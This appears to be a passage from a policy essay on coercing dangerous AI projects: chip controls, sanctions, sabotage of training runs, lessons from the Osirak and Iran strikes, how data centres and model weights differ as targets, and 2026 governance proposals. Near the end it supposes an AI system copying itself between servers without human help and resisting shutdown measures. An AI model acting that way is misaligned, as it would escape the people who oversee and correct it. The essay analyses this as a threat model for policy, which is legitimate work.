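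The United States began restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022 and has changed the rules several times since. Chinese companies still produced strong models such as DeepSeek-R1, though they might have produced stronger ones with more chips. The policy would have trouble meeting the criterion of right intention. Washington justified it mainly by the military uses of AI and did not put similar limits on American developers, so Beijing has little reason to see it as a measure to protect humanity. China has less control over the chip supply, but in 2025 it restricted exports of rare earths, which many high-tech industries need.

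Sanctions can freeze a developer's bank accounts within days, but changing a government's policy usually takes much longer. If the United States and China acted together, they could deprive a small country of money, cloud computing and chips at once. Other states have less power over an American developer, but they control access to their own markets. The European Union's AI Act, for example, lets regulators order a company to withdraw a general-purpose model from sale in Europe. The company would lose revenue but could continue training.

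Cyber operations are faster once somebody has broken in, and damaging a training run is more proportionate than bombing the building. But it may not achieve much, because developers save many copies of a model during training, and engineers who notice the sabotage can return to the last good one. Hidden sabotage lasts longer, but a government can't keep an operation secret while publicly explaining it and the conditions for stopping it. Developers will also improve their defences. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if AI projects became very resistant to sabotage, deterrence would depend on the threat of missiles alone and be "dangerously unstable".

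Apart from inspections, the measures that are easiest to justify are the slowest. This weakens the last resort test, because a government in a hurry can always argue that sanctions and export controls would take too long. States could reduce this problem by agreeing to start the slow measures early, on evidence far too weak to justify force. Another reason to start early, according to Barnett, is that governments may recognise the point of no return only after they have passed it.

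### Whether bombing Osirak worked

Air strikes are worth considering only if they stop the programme they hit. The longest-running debate about whether they do concerns Osirak, a research reactor near Baghdad that Iraq had bought from France. Eight Israeli aircraft destroyed it on 7 June 1981, before it began operating.

Saddam Hussein had privately told aides that Iraq needed nuclear weapons to confront Israel. But Bennett Ramberg argues in the Arms Control Association's *Osirak and Its Lessons for Iran Policy* that the Osirak reactor was a poor way to get them. French personnel were due to manage the reactor until 1989, inspectors would visit regularly, and automatic cameras would record activity around the core. Iraq would have had to divert material without being detected by any of them.

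Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, who interviewed Iraqi nuclear scientists after the 2003 invasion, writes in *Revisiting Osirak* (2011) that Israel's June 1981 attack on the Osirak reactor "triggered a covert nuclear weapons program that did not previously exist", while forcing Iraq to take a slower and more difficult technical route. Iraq turned to enriching uranium in secret, without French staff there to observe, and ten years later it was close to being able to build a bomb. As early as August 1981, the State Department judged that the raid had set Iraq back temporarily but might have heightened its interest, according to The Independent (2021).

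Others regard the Osirak raid as a success. +972 Magazine's *The myth of the Osirak bombing and the march to Iran* disagrees with them but quotes their claim that Iraq and Syria "never fully resumed" their programmes after Israel bombed their reactors. The claim seems right about Syria, which lacked the expertise to rebuild after Israel's 2007 attack, but it is hard to reconcile with what inspectors found in Iraq after 1991. Reiter, in *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the "Success" at Osiraq*, also doubts that the raid caused a substantial delay, partly because the reactor was poorly suited to making plutonium.

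Fuhrmann and Kreps (2012), in *Military Strikes against Iran's Nuclear Facilities*, give a more qualified defence. They examined every attack on nuclear facilities since 1941 and found that some had hindered the target country. In Iraq's case, it helped that the facilities were in one place and that France refused to assist the programme afterwards.

These findings are compatible, since a raid can make a country both more determined and less able to build a bomb. Nobody can establish whether Saddam would have started a serious weapons programme anyway, though his remarks to aides suggest that he might have. In 1991 American bombing missed significant parts of the secret programme because planners didn't know about them, and inspectors had to destroy what remained.

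In the Belfer Center's *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure*, Braut-Hegghammer suggests that the effect of an attack depends on how advanced the target's nuclear program is. A country just starting out may find rebuilding too expensive and have trouble finding suppliers, whereas one that has mastered the technology can rebuild faster and has more invested in doing so. She counts arguably only three comparable attacks in history, so this is only a plausible hypothesis. If it also holds for AI, strikes would work best against newcomers and worst against the United States and China.

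### Iran after June 2025

Iran's nuclear programme was much further along than Iraq's had been. Israel began bombing Iran on 13 June 2025, shortly before a planned sixth round of talks between the United States and Iran, and killed more than a dozen leading nuclear scientists. On 21 June the United States struck Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan. It dropped its largest conventional bomb, which it had never used in combat, on the deeply buried plant at Fordow.

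*Israel and U.S. Strike Iran's Nuclear Program* (Davenport, 2025) collects the competing damage estimates. President Trump called the programme "obliterated". The US Defense Intelligence Agency at first thought the strikes had set it back "maybe a few months". On 2 July the Pentagon announced a delay of one to two years, and Israel's atomic energy commission claimed "many years". Tulsi Gabbard, the US Director of National Intelligence, said Iran would need years to rebuild the three sites. Rafael Grossi, head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), thought Iran could resume enrichment within months. Some of these estimates measure different things, because a country can enrich some uranium long before it has rebuilt three large plants. The governments that carried out the strikes also had an interest in the higher figures.

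A later estimate is more useful because it measures how quickly Iran could build a bomb both before and after the strikes. The Miami Herald's *US intelligence indicates limited new damage to Iran's nuclear program, sources say*, a Reuters story from May 2026, reports that American agencies put the time at three to six months before the strikes and nine months to a year afterwards. On these figures, the strikes delayed Iran by about half a year. The estimate did not change after two months of the second war, which began in February 2026, partly because American forces had concentrated on conventional military targets.

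But this is how long Iran would need if it tried to rebuild. The best evidence in favour of the strikes is that Iran may not have tried. In March 2026, Gabbard told the Senate in writing that Iran had made no effort to rebuild its enrichment capability (Hall and Schneid, 2026, *Gabbard Says Iran Did Not Rebuild Nuclear Program After 2025 Strikes*). But in the hearing she said that Iran had been trying to recover from the damage and "maintained intention" to reconstitute the programme, according to Al-Monitor (2026).

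Trump had claimed that Iran was two weeks from a nuclear weapon. When a senator asked Gabbard whether the agencies had found an imminent nuclear threat, she replied that only the president could determine that. Under Article XII, the attacker likewise decides whether a threat is imminent.

The bombing also made the remaining programme harder to monitor. Iran's parliament suspended cooperation with the IAEA, which can no longer verify the whereabouts of about 440 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, enough for ten bombs if Iran enriched it further. Inspectors had planned to visit a newly declared enrichment plant at Isfahan on 13 June 2025, the day the bombing started. In November 2026 the IAEA still did not know exactly where the plant was or whether it held nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

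A few days later, the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" (Murphy 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*). They complained that the IAEA had lost track of the uranium for a year and a half. That is about three times as long as the delay the strikes are thought to have caused.

### How AI projects differ from nuclear programmes

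A large data centre is an easier target than Fordow. It usually stands above ground and uses a lot of electricity, and only a few factories can make replacement chips. Barnett writes that relatively few large data centres hold the vast majority of AI computing power, though the number of chips in smaller countries is growing rapidly. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips. Destroying several sites could therefore stop a country's largest training runs for as long as other governments kept it from buying replacements.

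After one attack, developers would probably spread their chips over smaller, hidden sites, much as Iraq hid its programme. Research into distributed training is making this easier. Supporters of mutual sabotage want data centres built in rural areas, where an attack would kill fewer civilians, and want rivals to monitor each other's progress. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* argues that monitoring is harder than they admit, and dispersal would make it even harder.

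Finished models are a much worse target. The weights of the top open models, the numbers that make up a trained model, take up about one terabyte and would fit on a portable drive. Training ordinarily creates many copies on different machines, and a few chips can run a copy. Even a government that deleted a dangerous model could not prove it had done so, and Barnett calls verifiable deletion an unsolved problem. Uranium is easier to deal with because Iran can't copy its 440 kilograms, and inspectors who found them could weigh them.

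A strike would therefore have to come before training finished. If a government waited for the results of capability tests, bombing the data centre might no longer remove the danger.

If an AI system could copy itself from server to server without human help, the options would be worse. Barnett cites a RAND report that discusses shutting down the global internet or disabling electronics with high-altitude electromagnetic pulses, and thinks even these measures might fail.

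The staff are few enough that a government might notice if a rival's best researchers disappeared into a secret project. Researchers can also move abroad and take their knowledge of the methods with them. David Albright, a former nuclear inspector, said of the killings of scientists in Iran that "knowledge can't be bombed, but know-how certainly can be destroyed". Ramberg found that killing three scientists who worked on Osirak did not stop that project. AI researchers publish much more than weapons designers do, so killing them would probably destroy less know-how, and it would be very hard to defend as a way of protecting civilians. The human staff will matter less once AI systems can do the research.

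### What governments and companies might accept

The proposals of late 2026 fall well short of the use of force. On 23 November António Guterres called on countries to develop, within a year, a global framework for managing AI risks, backed by independent oversight, according to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*. Two weeks earlier six countries, including France and Canada, had signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security with ten companies, among them OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The United States and China did not sign. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth*, in The Next Web, reports that the signatories promise outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, but set no common limits on risk.

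Two leading American developers have begun to discuss limits on AI capability. On 30 November Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that developers agree on how far AI may exceed human ability, and pass each limit only after showing adequate safeguards. They suggested measuring capability by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text (The Next Web, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). Four days later Jared Kaplan of Anthropic published the company's own figures and offered to collaborate, but argued in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable, is easy to game and would push developers towards more reinforcement learning.

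The exchange is a small version of the argument over pre-agreed criteria. Both companies seem willing to discuss a threshold before anyone reaches it, but they disagree about what to measure. Perplexity, like training compute, is easier to measure than danger. Any agreement would bind only the companies that joined, so a government would have to enforce it on the rest.

Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* describes three proposals from members of Congress, none of them law by 4 December, that would let the US government block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. That may be too late, for the reason METR gave about pre-release tests. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and let officials require limits on how fast capabilities grow. These measures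 are the most likely to stop a reckless American project, because the US government could use them without a foreign government's permission.

President Trump told foreign leaders on 19 November that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg. Earlier that month, Reuters had quoted him as saying "I don't mind guardrails", provided they did not leave the United States far behind China. China's *Global AI Governance Initiative*, from October 2023, supports international cooperation on AI risks but opposes "unilateral coercive measures" that disrupt the supply chain. That phrase covers American chip controls and would also cover Article XII. Trump's condition and China's objection are both compatible, at least on paper, with limits that bind the two countries equally, but neither statement commits anyone to negotiate such limits.
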